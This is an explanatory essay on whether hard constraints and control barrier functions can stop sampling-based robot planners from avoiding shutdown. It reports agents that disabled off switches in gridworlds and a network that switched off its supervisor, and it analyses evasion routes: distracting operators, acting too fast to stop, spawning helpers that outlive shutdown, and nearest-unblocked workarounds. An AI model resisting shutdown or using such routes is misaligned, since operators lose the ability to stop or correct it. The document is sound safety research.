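# Hard safety constraints in sampling-based planners as protection against shutdown avoidance

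## Planning by simulated trial, and why a planner may avoid being switched off

A sampling-based planner is a program that chooses actions by trial and error in a simulation. It draws many candidate sequences of actions, simulates the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and carries out the best sequence. Robots use such planners to push blocks, handle objects and find their way through mazes. In much recent work the simulator is a world model, which is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict the results of an action, rather than a hand-written physics engine.

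Control engineering has methods for keeping a machine out of states that its designers have ruled out, such as a collision with a wall. A planner carries out the plan with the highest score. If a shutdown lowers a plan's score, plans that interfere with the off switch may score higher than plans that leave it alone. Shutdown avoidance means acting to make one's own shutdown less likely or less effective. It conflicts with what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls interruptibility, which means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The question is whether the control methods used to prevent collisions could also prevent a planner from interfering with its off switch.

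### What a world model predicts

*EfficientTDMPC* (2026), part of the TD-MPC family of planning agents, uses a world model with three main parts. An encoder *h* compresses the current observation *s*, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers *z* = *h*(*s*), called the latent. A dynamics model *f* takes the latent and a candidate action *a* and predicts the next latent, *z*′ = *f*(*z*, *a*). A reward model *R* takes the same inputs and predicts the reward, a number that measures how well that step serves the task.

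The output of *f* has the same form as its input, so the program can feed it back in. Applying *f* ten times gives a ten-step forecast before the robot moves. The program does not have to turn this forecast into images. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TD-MPC2, which works entirely in latents and reconstructs no pixels. This reduces computation, but it also means that nobody can tell just by looking at a forecast whether the off switch still works in it.

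To score a sequence of *H* actions, the program adds up the predicted rewards along the way:

score = *R*(*z*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*z*₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*(*z*_{H−1}, *a*_{H−1}) + *V*(*z*_H)

The last term, *V*, is a learned estimate of all the reward still to come after the simulation ends. (Many systems also count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The formula leaves that out.)

Some systems don't predict reward. *LaLa-World* (2026) encodes an image of the goal and scores each plan by the squared distance between the final predicted latent and the goal image's latent, where smaller is better. A plan in which shutdown stops the robot halfway still scores badly, because the robot's final state doesn't resemble the goal image. With predicted reward, the same plan scores badly because the robot collects no delivery reward.

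### The planning loop

Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, give the loop for a robot that pushes a block across a table, a task for which no exact formula for the contact exists. Stripped down, it runs like this:

1. Encode the latest observations into latents.
2. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences.
3. Run each sequence through the world model.
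4. Score each predicted outcome.
5. Carry out the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence.
6. Observe again and return to step 1.

Engineers call this pattern of planning, acting briefly and planning again model predictive control, or MPC. Real motion drifts away from predicted motion, and a fresh observation keeps the errors from piling up. Systems differ in how much of a plan they carry out before replanning. The robot controller in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) executes a single action, while *DexLatentWorld* (2026), which plans for robot manipulation, executes the first part of each plan.

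In practice, planners usually repeat steps 2 to 4 several times for each decision, with each round sampling mostly near the sequences that scored well in the previous one. The two most common methods for this are the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Both require a lot of simulation. In Gao and colleagues' maze task, CEM made a median of 45,000 single-step predictions per solved problem.

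The loop chooses plans by their score, without checking them against a rule. Classical motion planning also requires the path to stay among collision-free states. Gao and colleagues point out that their learned model provides no such check. They rely on it to predict that the robot will not move into an obstacle, and on replanning to correct its mistakes.

### An off switch in a gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of simple environments on grids of at most ten cells by ten. One of them is the standard small test of how a score affects whether an agent avoids being switched off. The agent crosses a warehouse to a goal cell. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, every step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The route passes through a narrow corridor where, in the story, operators often have to stop the agent so that it does not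 run into workers. One tile in the corridor represents this. When the agent enters it, there is a 50% chance that it must stay there until the episode ends, losing a point at every step. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but using it requires a longer walk.

Pressing the button earns the most reward, but the designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. So they graded agents on a second measure, hidden from the agents, which counts reward only in episodes without an interruption.

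They trained two learning algorithms on the task. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated the test with four algorithms and again got a split, two against two. They also proved why the algorithms differ. Q-learning, which Rainbow builds on, estimates the value of each step by assuming the agent will take its own best action next. This estimate ignores operator overrides, so the agent has no incentive to prevent them. Evolution strategies search for the behaviour that actually collects the most reward, so an override that reduces reward counts against a behaviour, and agents trained this way disabled the switch.

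None of these algorithms plans by simulation, but the theory suggests that a sampling-based planner would behave like the ones that press the button if its world model has learned what the tile does. Its forecasts would then include the interruption, and its scores would include the resulting loss. This is an inference from how the loop computes a score, and neither pair of experiments tested it.

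Nothing about the button itself makes an agent press it, either. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent in a similar gridworld on a human's preferences between clips of behaviour, rather than on how fast it reached the goal, and the agent never pressed the button in 100 trials.

### The delivery example

An example with invented payoffs shows that the argument requires few assumptions. A robot earns 50 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for each step. If an operator stops the robot, its total is 0. The direct route takes 7 steps and crosses a tile where the operator stops the robot half the time. Another route takes 11 steps and passes over a button that disables the stopping mechanism.

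Direct route: 0.5 × (50 − 7) + 0.5 × 0 = 21.5

Route over the button: 50 − 11 = 39

The planner takes the second route and disables the switch. Staying switched on affects the score only because a stopped robot delivers no parcels. Neither line includes a term for survival, and the choice involves no instinct or fear.

The result also does not depend on a harsh penalty for shutdown. The delivery robot scores zero when stopped, which is mild compared with the gridworld, where a stopped agent keeps losing a point per step. If the robot instead lost 100 points whenever an operator stopped it, roughly what an agent loses over a full episode in the gridworld, the direct route would be worth 0.5 × 43 − 0.5 × 100 = −28.5, and the case for the button would be even stronger.

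The result does depend on how often the switch fires. If *p* is the probability that the robot gets stopped on the direct route, pressing the button gives a higher expected return when 39 > (1 − *p*) × 43, that is, when *p* exceeds 4/43, or about 9%. At a stopping rate of one in twenty, the direct route has an expected return of 40.85 and the planner leaves the switch alone, because the four extra steps would reduce the return more than the occasional lost delivery does. Raising the value of the delivery from 50 to 500 lowers the threshold to 4/493, or about 0.8%, so a planner with a more valuable task has reason to prevent even rarer shutdowns.

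Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues for the general version. If an agent treats its goal as settled, and so sees no corrective value in a human override, the standing possibility of an override lowers the expected attainment of nearly any goal. This loss becomes an incentive only where some action that weakens the override gains the agent more than it loses, which is the same condition as the 9% threshold. A planner with a fixed scoring function fits the description of a settled agent rather well, since nothing it observes can revise the function.

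Philosophers dispute how widely such arguments apply. Clark discusses Gallow's objection that an agent with randomly selected desires has at most weak biases towards particular means, and that we should not consider it more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the argument starts from a goal that takes time to achieve, rather than a random one, and that early shutdown is by definition a loss for such a goal. This seems right for the delivery robot, whose designers chose the goal, but it doesn't settle how many real tasks give an agent a button it can reach and use.

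A trained network can cross the same kind of threshold. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy world in which a "child" network earns its own reward, plus a reward for care when it serves the requests of a "mother" that supervises it. The child can spend one step disabling the mother, after which nothing interrupts its own reward. In the training world, disabling the mother yields more reward once the reward for care drops below about 0.82 of the child's own reward. With the child's own reward set high, the child frequently switched the mother off in all five runs of each "stop" version, while in the "correction" versions the probability rounded to zero. To prevent the switch-offs, the reward for care would have to grow along with the child's own reward. The network learned this behaviour rather than planning it, but the trade-off is the same as in the delivery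 example.

One possible fix is to reward the robot for being stopped. With the original rewards, a stopping reward above 35 makes the direct route better. Above 43, however, being stopped scores higher than delivering, so the planner has reason to get itself stopped. The safe range between these values is narrow, and it shifts whenever the other rewards or the stopping rate change. This is why Leike and colleagues describe the problem as including both avoiding and seeking shutdown.

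The planner in this example treats the tile as a coin toss, but the tile may stand for an operator who has seen a worker in the corridor. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why ignoring the operator's reason matters. Suppose an action is worth *U* > 0 and a human will block it with probability *p* whatever *U* is. Waiting for permission is then worth (1 − *p*)*U* and going ahead is worth *U*, so waiting is never better. In this model, a press of the switch is a random event that carries no information about the action's value. Waiting can be better when the robot is unsure what the human values and treats a press as evidence about it, but that changes the robot's objective and does not constrain its plans.

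A planner also has to find a plan that presses the button, and such a plan looks bad at first because it leads away from the goal. CEM and MPPI are weak at finding plans like this. On the real block-pushing robot, Gao and colleagues included problems where the robot had to go around the block before pushing it. CEM and MPPI solved 5 out of 10, and a planner that explores a branching tree of possibilities solved 9. Some of today's planners may therefore leave an off switch alone because their search is poor. That safety would be fragile, since researchers are working to improve the search.

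### Which systems this concerns

All of this applies to agents that have a world model separate from the rest of the agent and explicitly search through it before acting. This combination is common in robotics and is becoming more general. Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2, trains one world model across hundreds of tasks and robot bodies. Not every agent with a world model qualifies. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes planning by simulated candidates from using the same models to train a reactive policy in simulation. Once deployed, such a policy goes from observation to action without comparing plans, so there are no candidate plans for a constraint to reject.

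Most deployed language-model agents fall outside the subject too. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes the common design as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. "Planning" there usually means the model writes out its next steps as text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of these agents are largely reactive, with no explicit model of how a website or a code repository will respond. It also surveys exceptions, which predict the next webpage or terminal output for each candidate action before choosing one. Methods for constraining planners could in principle apply to these exceptions.

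Most of the direct evidence on shutdown comes from studies of language models, such as the two below, rather than of planners that search a world model. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven language models 63,000 times. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and the highest rate for any one model on a whole set was 11.7%. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) adjusted the internal activity of a small language model to shift its answers towards accepting shutdown. It measured only which of two answers the model favoured and did not stop any actual process.

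Barrier functions limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its permitted states, and chance constraints limit the probability of breaking a condition. Researchers have tested both kinds of constraint in planners for robots that must navigate or handle objects without hitting anything. A search of the preprint literature found no experiment that applies either method to shutdown avoidance, so any claim about how these constraints would protect an off switch is an inference from how they protect robots and the things around them.

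## Writing "do not interfere with shutdown" as a constraint

A robot's designers can express "do not hit the wall" as a constraint that the distance to the wall stay above zero. A control method then enforces only the constraint as written, even if the designers intended more. "Do not interfere with shutdown" has no equally obvious formula. The delivery robot interferes by pressing a button, but a planner can lower its chance of shutdown in many other ways, some of which look like ordinary good work.

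### What the condition has to cover

Most attempts start from corrigibility, the property of an agent that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates them roughly as follows:

- S1: The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
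- S2: It does not stop humans from pressing the button.
- S3: It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
- S4: Any sub-agents or successors it builds also respect shutdown commands.
- S5: Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The original requirements concern incentives. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that gives the agent no reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. A constraint cannot do this, because it removes plans from consideration without changing their scores. At most, it enforces the same requirements as rules of behaviour. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, see an advantage in behavioural definitions because a tester can check them without access to the agent's internals.

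Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows why S2 and S3 both need stating. An agent has three actions. If it chooses Leave, it leaves the button alone and someone presses it with probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. (Thornley's critic David Thorstad calls this last action Press.) The actions change nothing else. Suppose the agent values carrying on at *u* and shutdown at *v*. An action that leads to a press with probability *x* is then worth

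(1 − *x*)*u* + *xv* = *u* − *x*(*u* − *v*)

If *u* is larger than *v*, this falls as *x* rises, so the agent ranks Prevent first, Leave second and Cause last. If *v* is larger, the order reverses and the agent chooses Cause.

Thornley proves the result from six conditions on the agent's preferences, without assuming numerical values. The three most important require the agent to think at least one step ahead, to prefer a higher chance of outcomes it prefers, and to care about what follows from manipulating the button but not about the manipulation itself. The others are consistency conditions, such as transitivity. A planner that ranks plans by expected score meets all six, as long as its score has no term for manipulating the button.

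A hard constraint removes Prevent from the agent's options, so an agent that would rather carry on chooses Leave, as the designers wanted. The constraint has no effect on an agent that would rather shut down, because that agent would choose Cause, which the constraint does not forbid. Soares and colleagues explain that this is dangerous because an agent that wants the shutdown button pressed but cannot reach it might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats blocking and causing shutdown as separate choices and requires that the agent attempt neither.

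*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Thorstad also objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather eat what it picks up on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise take a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on will go badly. Or it might care about respecting requests, in which case it would no longer be indifferent to manipulating the button once a request has been made. Thorstad argues that predicting catastrophe from the theorem requires assuming that the agent is badly confused about human wishes, or unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically.

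That is a fair complaint about general claims about future AI, but it applies less to a planner with a fixed scoring function. A request can change such a planner's forecast of what will happen, but it doesn't change how the planner scores outcomes unless its reward model has somehow learned that ignoring requests leads to trouble.

Thorstad also ties the problem to particular circumstances, and a designer could do the same with a constraint. A rule that applies only after someone has sent a stop command would forbid far fewer harmless actions. But it would not prevent the delivery robot from pressing the disable button, because the robot does so before anyone sends a stop command.

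### Four candidate constraints

Write *s*ₜ for the state at step *t* and *a*ₜ for the action the agent takes there. The simplest candidate is a list *F* of forbidden actions:

(a) *a*ₜ ∉ *F* for every step *t*

*F* might contain only "press the disable button". Checking the list requires hardly any prediction, because the actions are the planner's own choices.

A second candidate concerns the switch:

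(b) *W*(*s*ₜ) = 1 for every step *t*

*W*(*s*) is 1 if a stop command sent in state *s* would take effect, and 0 otherwise. Nayebi makes this precise by simulating one step from *s* in which the agent waits and the human replies "off", then checking whether the result is a shutdown state. Carey and Everitt write a similar condition, which they call obedience, as *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *H* = 0 is a request to shut down and *S* = 0 is shutdown. The "do" means that the calculation inserts the request by hand, so the formula describes whether a request would work, regardless of whether anyone would make one.

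The designers can also compare a plan with some reference behaviour, called the baseline:

(c) *P*(shutdown | plan) ≥ *P*(shutdown | baseline)

If the baseline is Thornley's Leave, this rules out Prevent, because *f* is below *g*, and allows Cause, because *h* is above *g*. Limiting the absolute difference between the two probabilities would rule out both. Nayebi also uses an absolute difference, but for the probability that the switch works rather than the probability that someone uses it.

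The last candidate is a reachability condition:

(d) for every visited state *s*ₜ: ∃*σ* ∀*α*, the agent is off by step *t* + *k*

Here *σ* is a strategy for the operator and *α* is anything the agent might do. In words, at every point along the plan, the operator has some way to stop the agent within *k* steps, whatever the agent does in the meantime. Alternating-time temporal logic can express statements like this. As *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains, the logic attaches a group of agents to each temporal operator, such as "next" or "eventually", so a formula can express that the agent's operator alone can stop it.

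Conditions (b) and (d) differ in how they assume the agent behaves. Nayebi's version of (b) tests the switch while the agent waits, whereas the reachability condition tests it against the agent's worst-case behaviour and sets a deadline. A finite deadline also makes checking more practical. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has modified it, but that an efficient check exists over a finite horizon.

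### Five test cases

For the delivery robot, assume that a stop command works anywhere in the warehouse unless the robot has pressed the disable button, and that the operator sends one half the time when the robot crosses the corridor tile. The candidates then give these results:

| Case | (a) Action list | (b) Working switch | (c) Baseline comparison | (d) Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the disable button | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, if the baseline crosses the tile | Forbids, with a margin |
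| Taking another route that misses the tile | Allows | Allows | Forbids, if the baseline crosses the tile | Allows |
| Finishing before the operator can react | Allows | Allows | Forbids, if the baseline is slower | Allows |
| Distracting the operator | Allows | Allows | Forbids, if the model predicts the effect | Forbids some forms |
| Starting a helper that carries on after shutdown | Allows | Depends on what "off" covers | Depends on what "off" covers | Depends on what "off" covers |
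| Harmless behaviour it forbids | Pressing the button for maintenance the operator ordered | Working while the switch is under repair | Faster work and safer routes | Routes close to the button |

The baseline comparison can permit even a plan that presses the disable button. If the baseline is the direct route, pressing the button lowers the probability of shutdown from 0.5 to 0 and violates the constraint. But if the baseline is standing still, the robot never enters the corridor and the operator never stops it. The baseline probability of shutdown is then 0, so every plan satisfies the constraint, including the one that presses the button.

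The reachability condition also rules out states near the button. If a stop command takes two steps to arrive, a robot one step from the button could press it first, so the condition fails there and the planner must keep the robot farther away. This margin is useful if the robot sometimes drifts off course, but it excludes any good route that runs beside the button.

The robot might also have a 13-step route that touches neither the tile nor the button. This detour earns 37 points, against an expected 21.5 for the direct route. The switch still works and the operator could use it at any moment, so (b) and (d) both allow the detour. Whether they should depends on why the operator stops robots on that tile. The detour escapes oversight if the tile is the only place with a camera, but if the operator is protecting workers in the corridor, the operator would have chosen a route without workers.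 The baseline comparison forbids the detour in both cases. In the gridworld this example comes from, the interruption happens only on the tile. If that were the only way to stop the robot here, the starting cell would violate both (b) and (d), and they would reject every plan, including the direct route.

Speed raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the operator has a 5% chance of stopping the robot at each step, wherever it is. An 11-step job then has a 43% chance of being interrupted and a 7-step job a 30% chance, so a comparison with the slower job counts the four saved steps as interference. But speed can also keep an operator from intervening in time. If the operator needs five steps to react and the robot can do something irreversible in three, the operator will be too late even though the switch works. Reachability with *k* = 5 also allows this.

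The constraint still lacks a rule that the operator must have *k* steps' notice before the agent takes any irreversible step. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes a comparable point about trains. The physics of braking determines how long a train needs to stop, so regulators set speed limits and minimum distances so that stopping remains an adequate response to the hazard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further, asking whoever controls the execution environment to halt the agent and, when necessary, reverse its effects.

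The working-switch condition does not catch distraction, because its calculation assumes that a stop request is sent. The baseline comparison does catch it if the world model predicts how the operator will respond, but it also catches honest reassurance. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent takes extra care to make a new sub-agent corrigible, and the programmers notice, trust the agent more and become less likely to press the button.

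A reachability constraint forbids distracting the operator away from the controls for more than *k* steps, because no strategy would then work in time. But it allows a distraction that leaves the operator at the controls and unaware of any reason to stop the agent, because the operator could still send the command immediately. Carey and Everitt address this gap by requiring vigilance, which means that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed has a lower expected value than stopping it, given the information available. They also require caution, which means that shutting the agent down must not leave the human worse off than a neutral outcome. Otherwise the agent could make itself indispensable, and a vigilant human would never want to stop it. Both requirements depend on what the human values, so they are far harder to check along a simulated plan than the state of a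 switch.

Designers also cannot assume that a better-informed operator solves the problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less often. It also describes a human and an assistant who both want to delete some files. Only the human knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the assistant knows which one the deletion code suits. If the assistant always waits for permission, the best expected payoff is 1. If it runs one kind of code without asking and waits with the other, the expected payoff is 1.75. A hard rule that it must always wait therefore lowers the expected payoff even when the human and the assistant have the same goal.

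Whether the constraint covers helpers depends on how it defines "off". *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an automatic interlock that stops the main agent but not a sub-agent it has already started. The main agent would build the sub-agent to improve its own score, so the sub-agent is unlikely to contain a copy of the interlock. *Low impact agency* (2023) finds the same gap in measures meant to stop an agent from gaining power. These measures cover only the agent's own states and actions, so they do not count power that it hands to a sub-agent. Carey and Everitt avoid the gap with a formula in which shutdown has happened only when the system and any sub-agents have shut down.

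With that wider meaning of "off", candidates (b), (c) and (d) all forbid a helper that nobody can stop. They may also forbid starting a conveyor belt or a long data backup, unless someone lists which processes count as helpers. That list can have the same gaps as a list of forbidden actions.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

If the designers ban only the disable button, the delivery robot, which would have earned 39 points by pressing it, takes the 13-step detour for 37. If they ban that route as well, the planner will still choose any other uninterrupted route of up to 28 steps over the direct one. The essay *nearest unblocked* describes the general pattern, in which designers exclude an optimiser's highest-scoring plan and its next choice is often a similar plan that has the same effect and narrowly avoids the exclusion. Similar plans tend to score well for the same reasons.

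The essay gives three preconditions for the problem: the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for the designers to describe every neighbour of a bad plan, and the system has no complete specification of what people value. The problem doesn't arise in tic-tac-toe, because a designer can check that no other square works like the centre. A sampling-based planner meets the first precondition by design. CEM, for example, searches by resampling near the best plans it has found so far.

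Thornley raises a related worry about training an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. The dislike might be too weak, so that a large enough reward outweighs it, or too narrow, so that it covers only the methods that came up in training. A hard constraint deals with the first problem, because no reward can make the planner choose a forbidden plan, but it can still be too narrow. A patient agent will also give up a lot to get around the constraint. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now will give up all 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

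One answer is to have the system learn the general rule behind the bans. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* imagines a cleaning robot whose owners forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. The robot would do better to infer that it should not break any vases. A commenter on the essay points out that such learning works when the unwanted rule is more complicated than the intended one, as with a ban on breaking vases of one colour, but fails when the unwanted rule is simpler.

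The designers can also write the broad condition themselves. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) recommends general principles over specific technical constraints for this reason, though its principles are human rights. Applied to shutdown, its argument favours reachability over the action list. Condition (d), which names no actions, covers every way of putting the agent beyond the operator's reach, including ways the designers never thought of, provided the model predicts the result. This leaves fewer gaps, but the test cases show that some remain: a job that finishes too quickly, an operator with no reason to act, and a helper that the definition of "off" leaves out. If such plans score well, a planner that can no longer disable the button will switch to them.

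Bajgar and Horenovsky also warn against designs in which a system optimises only its task and is occasionally stopped by a fixed blocker, because the system has an incentive to trick the blocker. Soares and colleagues compare such designs to a toaster that burns bread, whose makers respond by adding a refrigerating element. A constrained planner is open to this criticism even if it does not try to fool the check. It picks the highest-scoring plan among those that pass, so if plans that avoid shutdown score well, it will often pick one that the check wrongly let through.

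### A gridworld test with a short list of exploits

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a constraint of the listed kind against specification gaming, which means scoring well on the measured objective while failing the intended one. The test involves no off switch and no planning by simulation, but it shows what happens when designers penalise particular exploits.

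A cleaning robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering a dirty cell raises the sensor's score as much as cleaning it. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and made no deliveries, while the one that cleaned averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries.

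Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's score for 500 episodes of 40 steps each, on one fixed layout. In the final run it scored 23 on the sensor, used two rugs and delivered nothing. Osei trained a second network for 800 episodes, with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt and another 2 if it ended an episode still carrying dirt. It also scored 23, but used no rugs and made two of four possible deliveries.

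The penalty did not remove every exploit. Osei writes that the second network's final policy contained neither concealment nor abandonment, but the reported numbers include one unit of cost and no rugs, so the robot ended the run carrying dirt it had never delivered. The improvement is also hard to credit to the penalty alone, because the second network had 300 more episodes and learned partly from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote those recordings in the training data, and the network's true performance fell back towards that of the first. The comparison is suggestive at best, since each network had only one final run on one layout.

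The more interesting part is an accounting identity. Each unit of dirt that the robot deals with ends up under a rug, in the bin or still on board. Over an episode, therefore,

gain on the sensor = deliveries + cost

where cost counts the rugs and any undelivered load. If a hard cap keeps the cost at or below *K*, deliveries must be at least the sensor's gain minus *K*, in every episode and not just on average. Osei did not train a network under such a cap. The experiment used a fixed penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

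Suppose the delivery robot loses 100 points for pressing the disable button. If the parcel is worth 50 points, pressing the button gains the robot only 17.5 points over the direct route before the penalty, so it leaves the button alone. If the parcel is worth 500, the gain is 242.5 and the robot presses the button. *The Law of Stop* reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that ordinary utilities cannot represent an absolute ban on ignoring a stop command, since no finite penalty outweighs every possible task reward. Nayebi uses finite weights, but has to assume an upper limit on the task reward.

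Osei's guarantee holds because the gridworld allows so few exploits. The robot carries one unit of dirt at a time, and each unit it handles has one of three outcomes, so only two exploits are possible. Osei warns that the identity may fail where a single action can both advance and undermine the true objective. A fast delivery route that leaves the operator no time to react does both.

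## Barrier functions: what they guarantee and what they assume

A system can satisfy a constraint now even when it can no longer avoid violating it later. A robot speeding towards a wall satisfies "do not hit the wall" until the collision, even if it became too late to brake several seconds earlier. Control engineers therefore also limit how fast a system may approach a forbidden state. Barrier functions are one of their most common tools for this.

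### Staying inside the safe set

The designer chooses a function *h* whose value is positive in states that satisfy the constraint with some margin, zero in states at the boundary, and negative in states that violate the constraint. The safe set consists of the states with *h* ≥ 0. Yu's *Safety-Critical Control for Robots* gives the example of a robot arm near a round obstacle, where *h* depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the obstacle.

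A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it at all later times. This is a much stronger property than passing every test, because it covers every starting state in the set and has no time limit.

Some sets cannot have this property. *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (Cosner, 2025) gives the example of a rock thrown off a cliff with the requirement that it not hit the ground. The rock meets the requirement while it is in the air, but no controller can keep it there. When a system can be kept safe from some states, the designer looks for a smaller set in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system inside.

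Yu traces the mathematics to Nagumo's work in the 1940s, which looked only at the edge of the set: wherever *h* = 0, *h* must not be falling. Barrier functions extend this to the interior. In continuous time, the usual condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*ρh*, with *ρ* > 0

The constraint allows *h* to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where *h* is large. The maximum allowed rate of decrease shrinks with *h* and reaches zero at the edge.

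A sampling-based planner acts in steps, so it needs the discrete-time version, which Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, developed for walking robots. Its common form is

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *α*) *h*(now), with 0 < *α* ≤ 1

Here *α* is the largest share of the remaining margin that the system may use up in one step. The proof of forward invariance takes two lines:

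1. If *h*(now) ≥ 0, then *h*(next) ≥ (1 − *α*) *h*(now) ≥ 0, because 1 − *α* is never negative.
2. The next state is therefore in the safe set too, and the same argument applies to every step after it.

*Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) builds this condition into an MPC planner and notes that the lower bound on *h* decays exponentially. After *k* steps, *h* is at least (1 − *α*)^*k* times its starting value.

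*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that a controller that meets the continuous-time condition can become unsafe when a computer runs it in fixed steps. The discrete condition does not cover what happens between steps. This could matter for an off switch if the steps are long, because a robot might leave radio range and return within a single step, missing a stop command sent in the meantime.

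### Changing an action as little as possible

Engineers often enforce the barrier condition with a safety filter, which sits between the planner and the motors. The planner proposes an action *u*_plan, and the filter solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_plan‖² subject to the barrier condition

If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that does. In continuous time, if the machine's motion depends linearly on the action, finding that substitute is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly enough to steer a moving robot. *Control barrier function based quadratic programs for safety critical systems* (2019) demonstrates the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Agrawal and Sreenath found that in discrete time the problem is generally nonlinear and therefore harder to solve.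 Engineers can also put the barrier condition inside CEM or MPPI, where it applies to whole candidate plans.

Reward appears nowhere in the constraint, so a more valuable parcel cannot outweigh it as it could a penalty.

The filter can still interfere with the task. It corrects one action at a time without looking ahead, and Cosner notes that this often creates places where the robot gets stuck because the filter cancels the movement the task requires.

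### A robot that must stay in radio range

Suppose a stop signal reaches 100 m from its transmitter. A robot beyond that distance is out of its operator's control, so the designers set

*h* = 100 − distance

With the robot 80 m away, *h* = 20. If *α* = 0.1, the next value of *h* must be at least 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the robot may move at most 2 m outward. From 82 m it may move 1.8 m, then 1.62 m. After ten steps it can be no farther than about 93 m, and it never reaches 100 m.

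Now suppose the model's forecast of the robot's position can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, perhaps because the wheels slip. The filter can check only the predicted *h*, so the real one satisfies a weaker condition:

*h*(next) ≥ 0.9 *h*(now) − 0.5

The robot can now leave the safe set. If every error points outward and the robot always moves as far as the filter allows, it passes 100 m on the sixteenth step. Its drift is still bounded, because if *h* is at least −5, the next value is at least 0.9 × (−5) − 0.5 = −5. The guarantee has weakened from *h* ≥ 0 to *h* ≥ −0.5/0.1 = −5, so the robot may be up to 5 m out of range.

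The designers can repair this by requiring the predicted *h* to be 0.5 higher:

predicted *h*(next) ≥ 0.9 *h*(now) + 0.5

The error can reduce *h* by at most 0.5, so the real *h* meets the original condition again. However, the robot can no longer plan to enter the strip between 95 m and 100 m. At 95 m, *h* = 5 and the predicted *h* must be at least 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5, which rules out any planned outward movement. Errors can still push the robot past 95 m, but the filter then makes it plan to move back, and it never passes 100 m.

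| | Planned outward move allowed at 80 m | At 95 m | At 100 m | Farthest possible position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forecasts, no margin | 2 m | 0.5 m | none | 100 m |
| Error up to 0.5 m, no margin | 2 m | 0.5 m | none | 105 m |
| Error up to 0.5 m, margin of 0.5 | 1.5 m | none | must plan to return by 0.5 m | 100 m |

The 5 m overshoot matters more for an off switch than for most things engineers protect with barrier functions. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane can usually steer back with little harm done. A robot at 105 m cannot receive a stop command, so its return depends entirely on the software the operator might be trying to stop.

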